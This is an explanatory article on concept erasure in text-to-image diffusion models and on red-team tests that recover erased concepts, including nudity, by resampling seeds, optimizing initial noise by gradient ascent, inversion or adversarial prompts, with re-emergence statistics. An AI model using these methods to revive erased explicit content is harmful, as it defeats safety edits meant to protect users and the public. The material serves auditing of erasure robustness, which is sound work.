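# Optimizing the initial noise of diffusion models to recover erased concepts

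## How noise becomes an image and what concept erasure changes

Concept erasure is the editing of a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing a chosen object, artistic style or kind of content. It appeals largely because the alternatives are weak. Stable Diffusion, the openly released image generator used in most of this research, first came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone who had the code could switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, but it still produced explicit images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports 417 images with exposed body parts from 4,703 test prompts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Editing the weights of a finished model takes far less computation than retraining, and every copy of the edited weights includes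 the change.

To test whether an erasure holds, researchers usually search for prompts that bring the concept back. Newer tests keep the prompt fixed and change the model's other input, the random noise from which each image starts.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise. In training, developers blend a picture $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1),

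$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the blend. The coefficient $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean picture towards 0 for pure noise as the step number $t$ rises to $T$. (Some papers write it $\bar\alpha_t$.) A network that can estimate the noise in any blend can also start from nothing but noise and take it away in small steps until a picture remains.

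Denoising full-size pictures is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed space. An encoder shrinks each training picture, the denoising network (a U-Net) works only on the shrunken version, and a decoder turns the final result back into pixels in a single pass. With a compression factor of 8, a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid with a few channels. Generation begins with the initial noise, $x_T$, an array of that shape filled with Gaussian draws.

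A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers pass them to the U-Net. The network computes a query $Q$ at each location in the half-finished image. It also computes a key $K$ and a value $V$ from each text vector, by multiplying the vector by the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The layer's output is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the dimension of the keys. This is a mixture of the values, weighted by how well each word's key matches the query. Much of concept erasure consists of changing $W_K$ and $W_V$.

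On its own this gives the prompt a rather weak grip on the image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthened it by training one network both with and without prompts, dropping the prompt at random, and then combining two predictions at every step:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+g\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

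Here $c$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ an empty prompt, $\theta$ the network's weights and $g$ the guidance scale. At $g=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $g=1$ the model uses its ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 it moves beyond that prediction, further from the unprompted one. DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method, according to *Generative Models* (2026). Each step needs two forward passes of the network, or network evaluations, instead of one, so a 50-step image takes 100 of them.

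A sampler is the rule that turns the prediction $\hat\epsilon$ into the next, slightly cleaner array. For attacks on the initial noise the important one is DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\left(\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right)+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon.$$

The fraction comes from solving the blending equation for the clean picture, so it is the current estimate of $x_0$. The formula then mixes that estimate with the predicted noise again, at the lower noise level of step $t-1$. Older samplers also add random noise at each step. DDIM sets that term to zero, so $x_T$ is the only source of randomness.

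When Song and colleagues generated images from the same $x_T$ with 20 steps and with 1,000, the images shared most high-level features and differed only in details. With the older, random sampler, the same $x_T$ led to very different images. Because the DDIM rule is deterministic, it can also run in reverse, from an image to a noise that regenerates it. This is called inversion. On 32-pixel test images, without a prompt, the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 500.

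*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole procedure as a function of two inputs, the initial noise $x_T$ and the prompt $c$, so that $x_0=G_\theta(x_T,c)$. Users rarely handle $x_T$ directly. They choose a seed, a number that the computer's random generator uses to produce the noise array. With the prompt "a photo of a parachute" and a new seed, the model produces a different parachute picture. It produces the same picture again if the seed, prompt, weights and sampler settings all stay the same.

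Erasure changes $\theta$. Complete erasure would have to keep the parachute out of $G_\theta(x_T,c)$ for every noise the sampler might receive, which is a much stronger condition than keeping it out for most noises.

### What erasure edits

The best-known fine-tuning method is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), from the 2023 paper by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues. They wanted a new image distribution in which a picture loses probability the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

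$$P_\theta(x)\propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\eta$ for the strength of erasure. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and applying Bayes' rule turns this into a target for the noise prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big].$$

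To erase Van Gogh's style, the model being edited first generates a partly denoised image from his name. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that image with and without the name. The edited model learns to match the combination of these two predictions that classifier-free guidance would give with its sign reversed. The procedure needs no outside images and takes 1,000 updates of one example each.

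The effect of erasure depends heavily on which weights are tuned. The variant ESD-x, which tunes only the cross-attention layers, removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and barely changed the styles of other painters. ESD-u, which tunes everything in the U-Net except cross-attention, also removed elements of his style from images in other artists' styles. The ESD team therefore recommended ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for objects and explicit content, which can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

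UCE does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, looked for a new matrix $W$, in place of $W_K$ or $W_V$, that minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2.$$

$E$ holds the text vectors to erase and $P$ the ones to preserve. For a style like Van Gogh's, the target $v_i^*$ would be the old output for a broader word such as "art". The problem is ordinary least squares, so a single matrix formula solves it, and the edit takes less than a minute. Erasing 100 artists at once did little harm to image quality. FID, which measures distance from real photographs (lower is better), was 15.09, compared with 14.49 for the unerased model. Erasing 500 artists raised it to 72.40. The objective contains no images or noise arrays. UCE changes only how the network processes certain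 words.

Some defenders instead train the model against an opponent. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvUnlearn, which repeatedly finds a small change to the prompt that best revives the concept in the current model, then updates the model to erase the concept under that altered prompt. Adding this loop alone to ESD cut the success rate of a prompt attack on explicit content from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID worsened from 18.18 to 26.48. To recover quality, AdvUnlearn also penalizes changes to the model's predictions on unrelated prompts and edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net. STEREO, a related method, first searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them. In both methods the opponent controls only the text, while the noise stays random.

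Four other methods recur in the results on noise:

- FMN (Forget-Me-Not) fine-tunes the model to minimize the cross-attention maps that belong to the concept.
- SalUn (Saliency Unlearning) restricts fine-tuning to the weights that gradients mark as most influential for the concept.
- MACE trains a small add-on module for each concept and fuses the modules by a closed-form step, for up to 100 concepts, as *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it.
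- RECE repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's, each time removing text embeddings that can still regenerate the concept.

### Why training and tests centre on the prompt

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) examined seven erasure methods and found that all of them worked when the prompt named the concept. But when attackers optimized a new word vector for each concept, a classifier's average accuracy at recognizing the erased objects rose from 9.89% to 57.94%. This made hardening the text side a natural response.

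Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that most erasure methods intervene through the prompt or the text-conditioning weights. These weights include the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which make up only 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Methods such as ESD draw a fresh Gaussian noise array for each training update and minimize the expected loss over such draws. Komaei Koma and colleagues argue that if a concept appears from only a small region of the noise space, that region adds little to the expected loss, and 1,000 single-example updates may rarely sample it. They add that developers cannot just train for longer, because every further update risks damaging unrelated images.

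Testing has a similar gap, because benchmarks often use one fixed seed per prompt and so examine only one point in the noise space for each. A fixed seed makes comparisons fair and repeatable, since two erased models that start from the same $x_T$ differ only in their weights. Some evaluations use more samples, such as the ESD user study, which used four seeds per prompt, and the UCE team's tests, which generated 500 images for each erased object. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that concepts absent under the benchmark seed come back under others.

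### Counting a success

*TEA* (2026), which proposes an erasure method for the text encoder, sets the measurement out formally. The output for a prompt is random, with noise drawn independently of the prompt, and an indicator $\phi_c(y)$ equals 1 if image $y$ shows concept $c$ and 0 if not. The attack success rate over $N$ attempts is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_c(y_i).$$

It depends on what counts as an attempt, such as a single image or the best of twenty, and on the detector used in place of $\phi_c$.

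To detect explicit content, researchers commonly use NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, or Open-NSFW2, which gives each image a score. Komaei Koma and colleagues count an Open-NSFW2 score above 0.5 as a failure of erasure. For objects, researchers usually use ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, often on the ten classes of Imagenette, a small benchmark that includes parachutes. Separate classifiers recognize artistic styles. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, measures how closely an image matches the concept's name, so it works for any concept that has a name.

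Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, measured several of these methods on ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, classifiers recognized the concepts at these average rates:

| Method | What it changes | Erased concept | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention, closed form | 4.4% | 75.0% |
| RECE | Cross-attention, repeated closed form | 4.0% | 71.7% |
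| ESD-x | Cross-attention, fine-tuned | 3.6% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | Other U-Net layers, fine-tuned | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | Fine-tuned against adversarial prompts | 0.0% | 52.8% |

Every method looks close to perfect on the erased concept, but STEREO's score of zero comes with a sharp loss elsewhere. The ranking can also change with the choice of detector. Lu and colleagues tested plain gradient ascent too, which trains the model to make the concept less likely. Of the seven methods they compared, it had the second-lowest classifier accuracy on the erased concept, 0.6%, but the highest, and therefore worst, CLIP similarity to it.

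The problem gets worse when a detector also steers the search. Ho and Salimans raised this concern about an earlier form of guidance that followed a classifier's gradient, which can amount to an adversarial attack that raises the classifier's score without improving the image. Optimizing the noise to raise a parachute classifier's score carries the same risk. One remedy is to use one model for guidance and another for evaluation, as Komaei Koma and colleagues did in training their defence, and to have people look at the images.

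### Who can change the noise

To test different initial noises, a tester must at least be able to choose the seed. They enter a prompt and a seed, look at the image, and try another seed. With this black-box access, the tester can only submit queries and see outputs, and every initial noise they can try is an ordinary Gaussian sample.

Some software also accepts a user-supplied noise array. Without access to the weights, a tester can then combine two arrays, change one slightly, or supply noise obtained by inverting a photograph. The tester can also supply arrays that no seed would plausibly produce, but a success with such an array is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

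A tester who has the model's weights (white-box access) can calculate how each entry of $x_T$ affects a concept score and adjust all the entries together. This access is normal for openly released models, and the ESD paper claimed that its method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The unerased Stable Diffusion weights are also public, and some attacks use them as a guide. Anyone who only wanted Van Gogh pictures could run the unerased model instead, so white-box attacks are useful mainly for auditing the erasure.

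## The search for a starting noise as an optimization problem

A test that changes only the noise is a search. The tester fixes the erased weights $\theta$ and the prompt $c$, for example "a photo of a parachute". They choose a concept score $s$, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to "parachute", and look for the initial noise that scores highest:

$$\max_{x_T}\; s\big(G_\theta(x_T,c)\big)\quad\text{while } x_T \text{ stays typical.}$$

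Noise is typical if its statistics, including its length, match those of an ordinary Gaussian draw. Some methods allow only typical noise, while others subtract a penalty from the score when the noise is atypical.

Researchers use the same objective on unedited models, and much of the evidence on how such searches behave comes from that work. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng et al., 2024) starts from a Gaussian draw and adjusts it to raise a reward, such as a rating of how attractive the image is. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski et al., 2023) reverses the sign and looks for noise with which a model fails to draw a cat when prompted for one.

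Dropping the typicality condition makes the search easier and the result less informative. When Tang and colleagues optimized an image of a black duck for brightness, the duck was white after 50 gradient steps. They attribute such failures to noise that has moved into regions Gaussian sampling almost never reaches. The network was not trained on such inputs and can make large errors on them.

### Drawing, searching and climbing

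The simplest approach is to draw new seeds independently. If a share $p$ of all noises leads to a parachute, the chance of at least one parachute in $N$ draws is $1-(1-p)^N$, and the first one takes $1/p$ draws on average. Every noise is typical by construction, and the tester needs only black-box access. But failed draws don't help the tester choose the next one.

A score-guided search uses earlier results. *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) generates images from several variations of one noise, scores them, and combines the scores to estimate which direction of change in the noise raises the score. It alternates between coarse and fine rounds, and it can restart from fresh noise to avoid getting stuck. The method needs no gradients, but the tester must be able to supply a noise array.

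Gradient ascent calculates the uphill direction instead of estimating it from trials:

$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+\ell\,\nabla_{x_T}\,s\big(G_\theta(x_T,c)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the step size. The gradient comes from applying the chain rule backwards through the sampler, which requires the weights and, in the basic version, a differentiable score.

Tang and colleagues proved that if the gradient changes smoothly with the noise and the steps are small enough, each step raises the average score over random starts until the gradient reaches zero. The proof doesn't guarantee a high final score. *CARINOX* (2025) notes that a poor starting noise can leave the optimizer at a poor solution, so it refines several starts and keeps the best image.

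### The Gaussian shell

The initial noise of Stable Diffusion v1 has $4\times64\times64=16{,}384$ entries. Its squared length is the sum of 16,384 squared draws, each averaging 1, so its length is close to $\sqrt{16{,}384}=128$. The deviations largely cancel across so many entries. Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) note in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* that the variance of the length is only about 0.5. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.7, so nearly all draws have lengths between 126 and 130 and lie in a thin shell around the origin.

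This can seem odd, because the Gaussian density is highest at the origin. The negative log-likelihood of a noise array with $d$ entries is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(x_T)=\frac d2\log(2\pi)+\frac{\lVert x_T\rVert^2}{2},$$

which is smallest when every entry is zero. But there is very little space near the origin. The amount of space at distance $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$ while the density falls as $e^{-r^2/2}$, and the product of the two peaks at $r=\sqrt{d-1}$, almost exactly 128. A single point at the origin is denser than any point on the shell, yet the shell contains practically all the probability.

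Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) had to deal with this problem in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* because they investigated how likely the starting noises of erased images are. A figure in the paper's supplement shows images for the caption "cat" from a single noise array rescaled to five lengths. The last column of the table below is calculated from the standard deviation of 0.7.

| Length of the noise | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from 128, in standard deviations |
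|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15K | 181 below |
| 100 | 20K | 40 below |
| 128 | 23.2K | 0 |
| 150 | 26.3K | 31 above |
| 180 | 31.2K | 74 above |

The zero array has the highest likelihood but produces a poor image. Samuel and colleagues measured the same effect over many images, and found that FID and classifier accuracy both worsened as the length moved away from 128 in either direction. A tester should therefore look for a likelihood close to that of ordinary draws, rather than the highest one. Ordinary draws have a negative log-likelihood of about 23.2K, with a standard deviation of about 90.

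Keeping a search on the shell is easy. After each step, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, rescale the noise to the length of the original draw. The update in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) likewise changes the direction of the noise and preserves its length. *CARINOX* uses a penalty instead, based on how likely a Gaussian draw is to have the given length. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, write this penalty out as

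$$\frac{\lVert x_T\rVert^2}{2}-(d-1)\log\lVert x_T\rVert,$$

which is smallest at a length of $\sqrt{d-1}$.

Length is a weak test, however, because an array in which every entry equals 1 has a length of exactly 128 but no randomness. Hwang and colleagues show that the image still degrades when the entries follow a bell curve but form a spatial pattern. They also compare the array's power spectrum, the strength of its patterns at each frequency, with that of independent draws. Tang and colleagues cut the array into many short pieces and check the pieces' mean and covariance, then repeat the check after random reshuffles. *NoiseTilt* (2026) also treats a matching length as only part of what makes an array compatible with Gaussian noise.

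### A concept behind a threshold

A toy model shows how differently the three kinds of search can perform. Let $u$ be a fixed unit vector in noise space, and suppose that the parachute appears exactly when $u\cdot x_T>a$ for some threshold $a$. Suppose too that the concept score rises steadily with $u\cdot x_T$. Because the Gaussian noise is rotationally symmetric, $u\cdot x_T$ follows a standard normal distribution, however many entries the noise has.

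| Threshold $a$ | Share of draws that succeed | Average cost of sampling, in network evaluations | Length after a direct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | about 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 128.02 |
| 5 | about 1 in 3.5 million | 350 million | 128.10 |

The costs assume 100 network evaluations per image, as for 50 steps with guidance. The last column assumes a noise of length 128 with no component along $u$, which the tester moves straight to the threshold:

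$$x_T'=x_T+(a-u\cdot x_T)\,u.$$

The move is at right angles to the original noise, so the squared lengths add, and $\sqrt{128^2+5^2}$ is barely more than 128.

Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 5 means sampling needs about 35,000 times as many draws. Gradient ascent has to travel roughly twice as far, because in this model the gradient points along $u$ from everywhere. A search without gradients could make random changes that stay on the shell and keep each one that raises the score. Most of each change would be in the 16,383 other directions, but the small gains along $u$ add up, and with changes of a suitable size the search would pass $a=5$ in fewer than 100 trials on average.

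So gradient ascent can find a noise that a user trying random seeds would almost certainly never draw. Measuring the noise's length would not reveal this, because a change of 0.1 in length is only about a seventh of the ordinary variation between draws, and rescaling removes the change entirely.

Whether broader tests help depends on the direction $u$. If $u$ has equal entries, a move of 5 along it raises the average entry of the noise by $5/128\approx0.04$, which is five times the average's standard deviation. A strict test of the mean would detect this, but the change would usually stay within the threshold of 0.05 that Liu and colleagues set for the mean. If $u$ itself looks like random noise, the mean, variance and spectrum hardly change. Someone who knew $u$ beforehand could still measure the noise along it and find a five-sigma value. A large value along a direction chosen after seeing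 the noise is not evidence of a move, because every ordinary draw extends about 128 units along its own direction.

The toy region's flat boundary is the hardest case for distance. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that among all regions with the same probability, a region with a flat boundary has the fewest draws close to it. So if the concept's region has the same probability as the toy region with threshold $a$, then whatever its shape, the share of draws within distance $r$ of it is at least $\Phi(r-a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the same inequality to bound how far a Gaussian draw must move before an image changes class.

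With $a=5$, at least half of all draws lie within 5 units of a region that only one draw in 3.5 million lands in. Even if only one draw in $10^{100}$ produced a parachute, half of all draws would lie within about 21 units of a noise that produced one. By comparison, two independent draws are typically 181 units apart. A short distance between the starting noise and a successful one is therefore poor evidence that the concept is common.

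### Where real models differ

The inequality guarantees that a successful noise is nearby if the concept has any probability, but it gives no way to find it. In a real model, the score can have many local peaks, and *MIRA* (2025) shows that tiny changes to the initial noise can produce markedly different images from the same prompt. The gradient may then point towards a small local improvement and away from the concept. Gradients can also shrink as they are propagated back through many denoising steps, which Liu and colleagues found to be a serious obstacle for ordinary gradient attacks.

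A more basic problem arises if the score stays flat until the concept appears. A classifier might give nearly the same score to every image without a parachute. Gradient-based and guided searches would then have no signal to follow and would lose their advantage over random seeds.

The toy model also treats the score and the concept as the same thing. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between them when they searched Stable Diffusion 2.1 for noise that made the requested object disappear. The classifiers counted an ordinary gradient attack as successful in 64.3% of runs, but human judges found real failures of the image model in only 12.5%. In most of the others, the attack had fooled the classifiers. Their own method, which combines several classifiers and an approximate gradient, reached 100% by the automatic measure and 80.7% by human judgment. In a separate comparison over 40 repetitions,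 adding one of those classifiers, trained only on object outlines, raised the share of genuine failures from 32.5% to 77.5%. These searches removed objects from images rather than restoring them, but a search for an erased parachute can exploit a classifier's mistakes in the same way.

A noise found by gradient ascent need not be rare. Liu and colleagues found that, for some object categories their search had identified as fragile, random sampling also produced images unrelated to the prompt 2.7% of the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 9.2% of the time in version 1.5. Those rates correspond to thresholds below 2 in the toy model. A gradient search could succeed equally well with a threshold of 2 or 5, so random sampling is needed to distinguish them.

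### Why existence alone proves little

There is also a mathematical reason to expect that some noise will produce almost any image, including one of an erased concept. As its steps become infinitely small, a deterministic sampler follows a differential equation called the probability flow ODE, which *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced. At each moment, the equation assigns one velocity to every point in the space of noisy images. If the velocity varies smoothly enough between points (formally, if it is Lipschitz), two paths never meet. Different noises therefore end at different images, as *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) notes. Inversion is also exact in this limit, so every image leads back to a noise that regenerates it. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) uses this two-way correspondence to translate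 images from one domain to another.

In Stable Diffusion, the correspondence holds between the noise and the compressed 4 × 64 × 64 image that the decoder turns into pixels. Under an ideal sampler, any compressed photograph of a parachute has a starting noise in the unerased model and in every erased version whose network is smooth enough. This is true even if the network has learned nothing about parachutes, and *TINA+* (2026) reports that inversion can yield concept-like images from a randomly initialized model.

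Real samplers only approximate this. Wallace and colleagues stress that DDIM is invertible only in the limit of infinitely fine steps, which no run reaches. Tests also accept approximate copies, so many noises can succeed for one picture. In a model from which ESD had erased garbage trucks, Rusanovsky and colleagues found 1,000 noises that each reconstructed the same garbage truck reasonably well. The average cosine distance between these noises was 0.71, compared with about 1 for independent draws, so they were far apart but still had a good deal in common.

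Erasure cannot remove every starting noise that produces a parachute, but it can make such noises rare. Their rarity depends on their total Gaussian probability, and a single successful noise gives only indirect evidence about that total. Still, an atypical noise suggests that the image fits the model badly. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church photograph into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result through a model with churches erased. The recovered noise had a negative log-likelihood of 23.89K, about seven standard deviations above the average for ordinary draws, and it reconstructed the scrambled picture poorly. The intact photograph gave 23.05K, about two standard deviations below that average.

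A typical noise is harder to interpret. Rusanovsky and colleagues test the hypothesis that a properly erased model has no high-likelihood noise that yields a high-quality image of the concept. This standard is very demanding. A model that still produced a parachute from one random noise in 3.5 million would fail it, because a noise's likelihood depends only on its length and the rare successful noises have ordinary lengths. The standard makes sense if an attacker can supply any noise array, but the same erasure would be close to perfect against someone who can only choose seeds.

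The search methods also differ in how much outside information they can add to the noise. Picking the best of 100 seeds adds at most $\log_2 100$, or fewer than 7 bits, and even picking from 3.5 million adds only about 22. Gradient ascent can use everything the parachute classifier has learned to set 16,384 adjustable numbers. Inversion starts with a finished picture of a parachute. The noise array has exactly as many entries as the compressed picture, so it can carry the whole image, and the network may contribute very little. A parachute from one of a few random seeds is much stronger evidence of what the model kept than one found by gradient ascent or inversion, because nearly all the information in the picture must have come from the weights and the prompt.

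## What happens when only the random seed changes

The simplest way to test an erased model is to generate images from random seeds. The share of images that show the concept estimates $p$, the probability that the model still generates it from random initial noise.

The seed strongly affects the output even in models with nothing erased. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested eight seeds on prompts asking Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of the same kind against various backgrounds. One seed produced 14 correct images out of 16, while another produced only 3. Each seed also tended to place the objects in particular parts of the image. A benchmark that uses the same seed for every prompt therefore can't rely on having many prompts to average out the effect of a lucky seed.

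A new seed changes the initial noise and, with samplers that add noise during generation, the later noise too. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) separated the two effects by switching seeds partway through generation. The content depended on the initial noise, and the noise added later had no visible effect. Song and colleagues had seen very different images from the same initial noise with an older random sampler, so the 2024 result may not hold for every model.

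### One seed against twenty

Komaei Koma and colleagues ran the test on explicit content, using 200 prompts drawn at random from the nudity subset of the benchmark introduced in *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and nine erased versions of it. They ran each prompt once with the benchmark's fixed seed (200 images per model), then with 20 random noises (4,000 images per model), and counted failures with Open-NSFW2.

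To find out what testing with a fixed seed misses, they also calculated a re-emergence rate. They excluded every prompt that failed with the fixed seed and generated 20 images from each remaining prompt, using different seeds. The re-emergence rate is the share of those images that showed the concept.

Four of the methods are new here. SAFREE steers the prompt's embedding away from the concept during generation, without changing the model's weights. ACE applies the erasure to the model's predictions both with and without a prompt. EAP finds the concepts that erasure would damage most and protects them. RECELER adds small eraser modules to the network. The first two columns below give the published counts as percentages.

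| Model | Failures, fixed seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Re-emergence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| RECELER | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.75% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

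The paper's headline re-emergence rate of up to 55% comes from FMN and is easy to misread. FMN failed on 152 of the 200 prompts with the fixed seed, so its rate is calculated from the remaining 48. The unerased model scores 70% on the same measure. FMN's 55% mostly shows that it erased very little, which was already obvious from the fixed-seed results. The rates for UCE and ESD are more informative, because a one-seed test makes those models look considerably safer.

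### What one seed hides

ESD's overall failure rate was 14.0% with the fixed seed and 12.75% with 20 seeds, and most of the other methods show similarly small differences. This is expected if the fixed seed is typical, because one image from each of 200 prompts then gives a fair, though noisier, estimate of the overall rate. But testing a single seed can miss prompts that fail only with other seeds.

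The re-emergence rate makes it possible to work out how unevenly the failures are spread. Suppose prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, and these probabilities have mean $m$ and variance $V$ across the prompts. A prompt passes the fixed seed with probability $1-p_i$, so the expected re-emergence rate is

$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p_i]}=m-\frac{V}{1-m}.$$

If all prompts failed equally often, $V$ would be zero and $r$ would equal $m$, so passing the fixed seed would not make a prompt any less likely to fail on another seed. If each prompt either always failed or never did, $r$ would be zero and one seed would be enough to test each prompt. ESD lies between these two cases, with $m$ at 12.75% and $r$ at 7%. The standard deviation of $p_i$ is therefore about 22 percentage points, which is large relative to the mean, so many prompts must fail very rarely while a few fail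 often.

With ESD, 172 prompts passed with the fixed seed, and about 240 (7%) of their 3,440 further images failed. If the total of 510 failures covers the same 20 seeds, the 28 prompts that failed with the fixed seed produced the other 270, or 48% of their images. By this rough count, a prompt that failed with the fixed seed was about seven times as likely to fail with another seed as one that passed. But nearly half of ESD's failures came from prompts that a one-seed test would have cleared.

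ACE failed on as many prompts with the fixed seed, and its overall failure rate is almost the same, but its re-emergence rate is only 4%. By the same count, about 28% of its failures came from prompts that had passed with the fixed seed. ACE's failures are concentrated in fewer prompts, so testing with a single seed catches more of them.

Prompts differ in this way before any erasure. Ren and colleagues define a prompt's effectiveness as the share of random seeds with which it produces the unwanted content. They found that most prompts in I2P, the dataset most widely used for such tests, have low effectiveness. To save computation, they recommend keeping only prompts that produce it with at least four of five seeds. Across the erasure methods they compared, results on these prompts and on the full explicit-content set correlated at 0.984. This supports using the smaller set to rank methods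 by their average result, but that set leaves out the prompts that produce the concept only occasionally, which a test with a single seed is most likely to miss.

### The chance of a failure in twenty draws

A user can request several images from the same prompt. If the erased concept reappears in each image independently with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in 20 images is $1-(1-p)^{20}$. This is about 77% for ESD, which has a re-emergence rate of 7%, about 56% for ACE at 4%, and about 18% for SalUn at 1%. For UCE and MACE, it is more than 99%.

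These figures are upper bounds on the share of passing prompts that would fail at least once, because a re-emergence rate is an average over prompts with different values of $p$. The curve $1-(1-p)^{20}$ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its average over prompts can't exceed its value at the average $p$. A second failure from the same prompt raises the average rate but doesn't add to the number of prompts that have failed. If one passing prompt in seven failed half the time and the rest never failed, the average would still be about 7%, but only about 14% of the prompts would fail at least once in 20 draws.

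If the failure probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with the mean and variance calculated above for ESD, about a third of the passing prompts would fail at least once in 20 further draws. This is a rough estimate that depends on the assumed distribution, but it is probably closer to the truth than 77%.

The formula is exact when one prompt is repeated with new seeds. Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested erased objects, generating 500 images of each with different seeds and using ResNet-50 to count the images in which the object was recognizable. The unerased model produced a recognizable parachute in 98.0% of images. After erasure, the rate was 1.4% with UCE, 0.4% with ESD and RECELER, and 0.0% with ACE and EAP. With UCE, a user who tried 20 seeds would have a 25% chance of getting at least one parachute, and it would take 71 seeds on average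 to get the first. With ESD, the chance would be 8% and the average would be 250 seeds, or about 25,000 network evaluations.

At rates this low, a handful of classifier mistakes could account for every parachute counted. A count of zero also doesn't show that the model can no longer generate parachutes, because a model that produced one from 0.6% of noises would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 500 images.

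Evaluations differ in how many images they generate per prompt. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates three and counts the prompt as a failure if any is unsafe. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) generates ten and reports both the share of unsafe images and the share of prompts with at least one. If each image from a prompt had a 7% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe image would be 20% with three images and 52% with ten.

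By comparison, Chin and colleagues' method changes the prompt. It uses one fixed seed for each prompt and searches for wording that makes an erased model produce explicit content again. When they tried the successful prompts against ESD with ten new seeds each, an average of just over seven of the ten worked. That result isn't directly comparable with ESD's 7% because the experiments used different prompts and detectors, but the optimized wording clearly wasn't tied to its original noise. The wording had raised $p$, whereas changing the seed only draws another sample at the prompt's existing $p$.

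### Detectors and people

All the re-emergence rates depend on Open-NSFW2. Komaei Koma and colleagues repeated the overall count with NudeNet, and asked five students to label 2,000 images per model, from 100 prompts with 20 seeds each. The share of images with explicit content was:

| Model | NudeNet | Open-NSFW2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 67.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 17.2% | 33.5% | 49.7% |
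| EAP | 9.9% | 28.6% | 37.0% |
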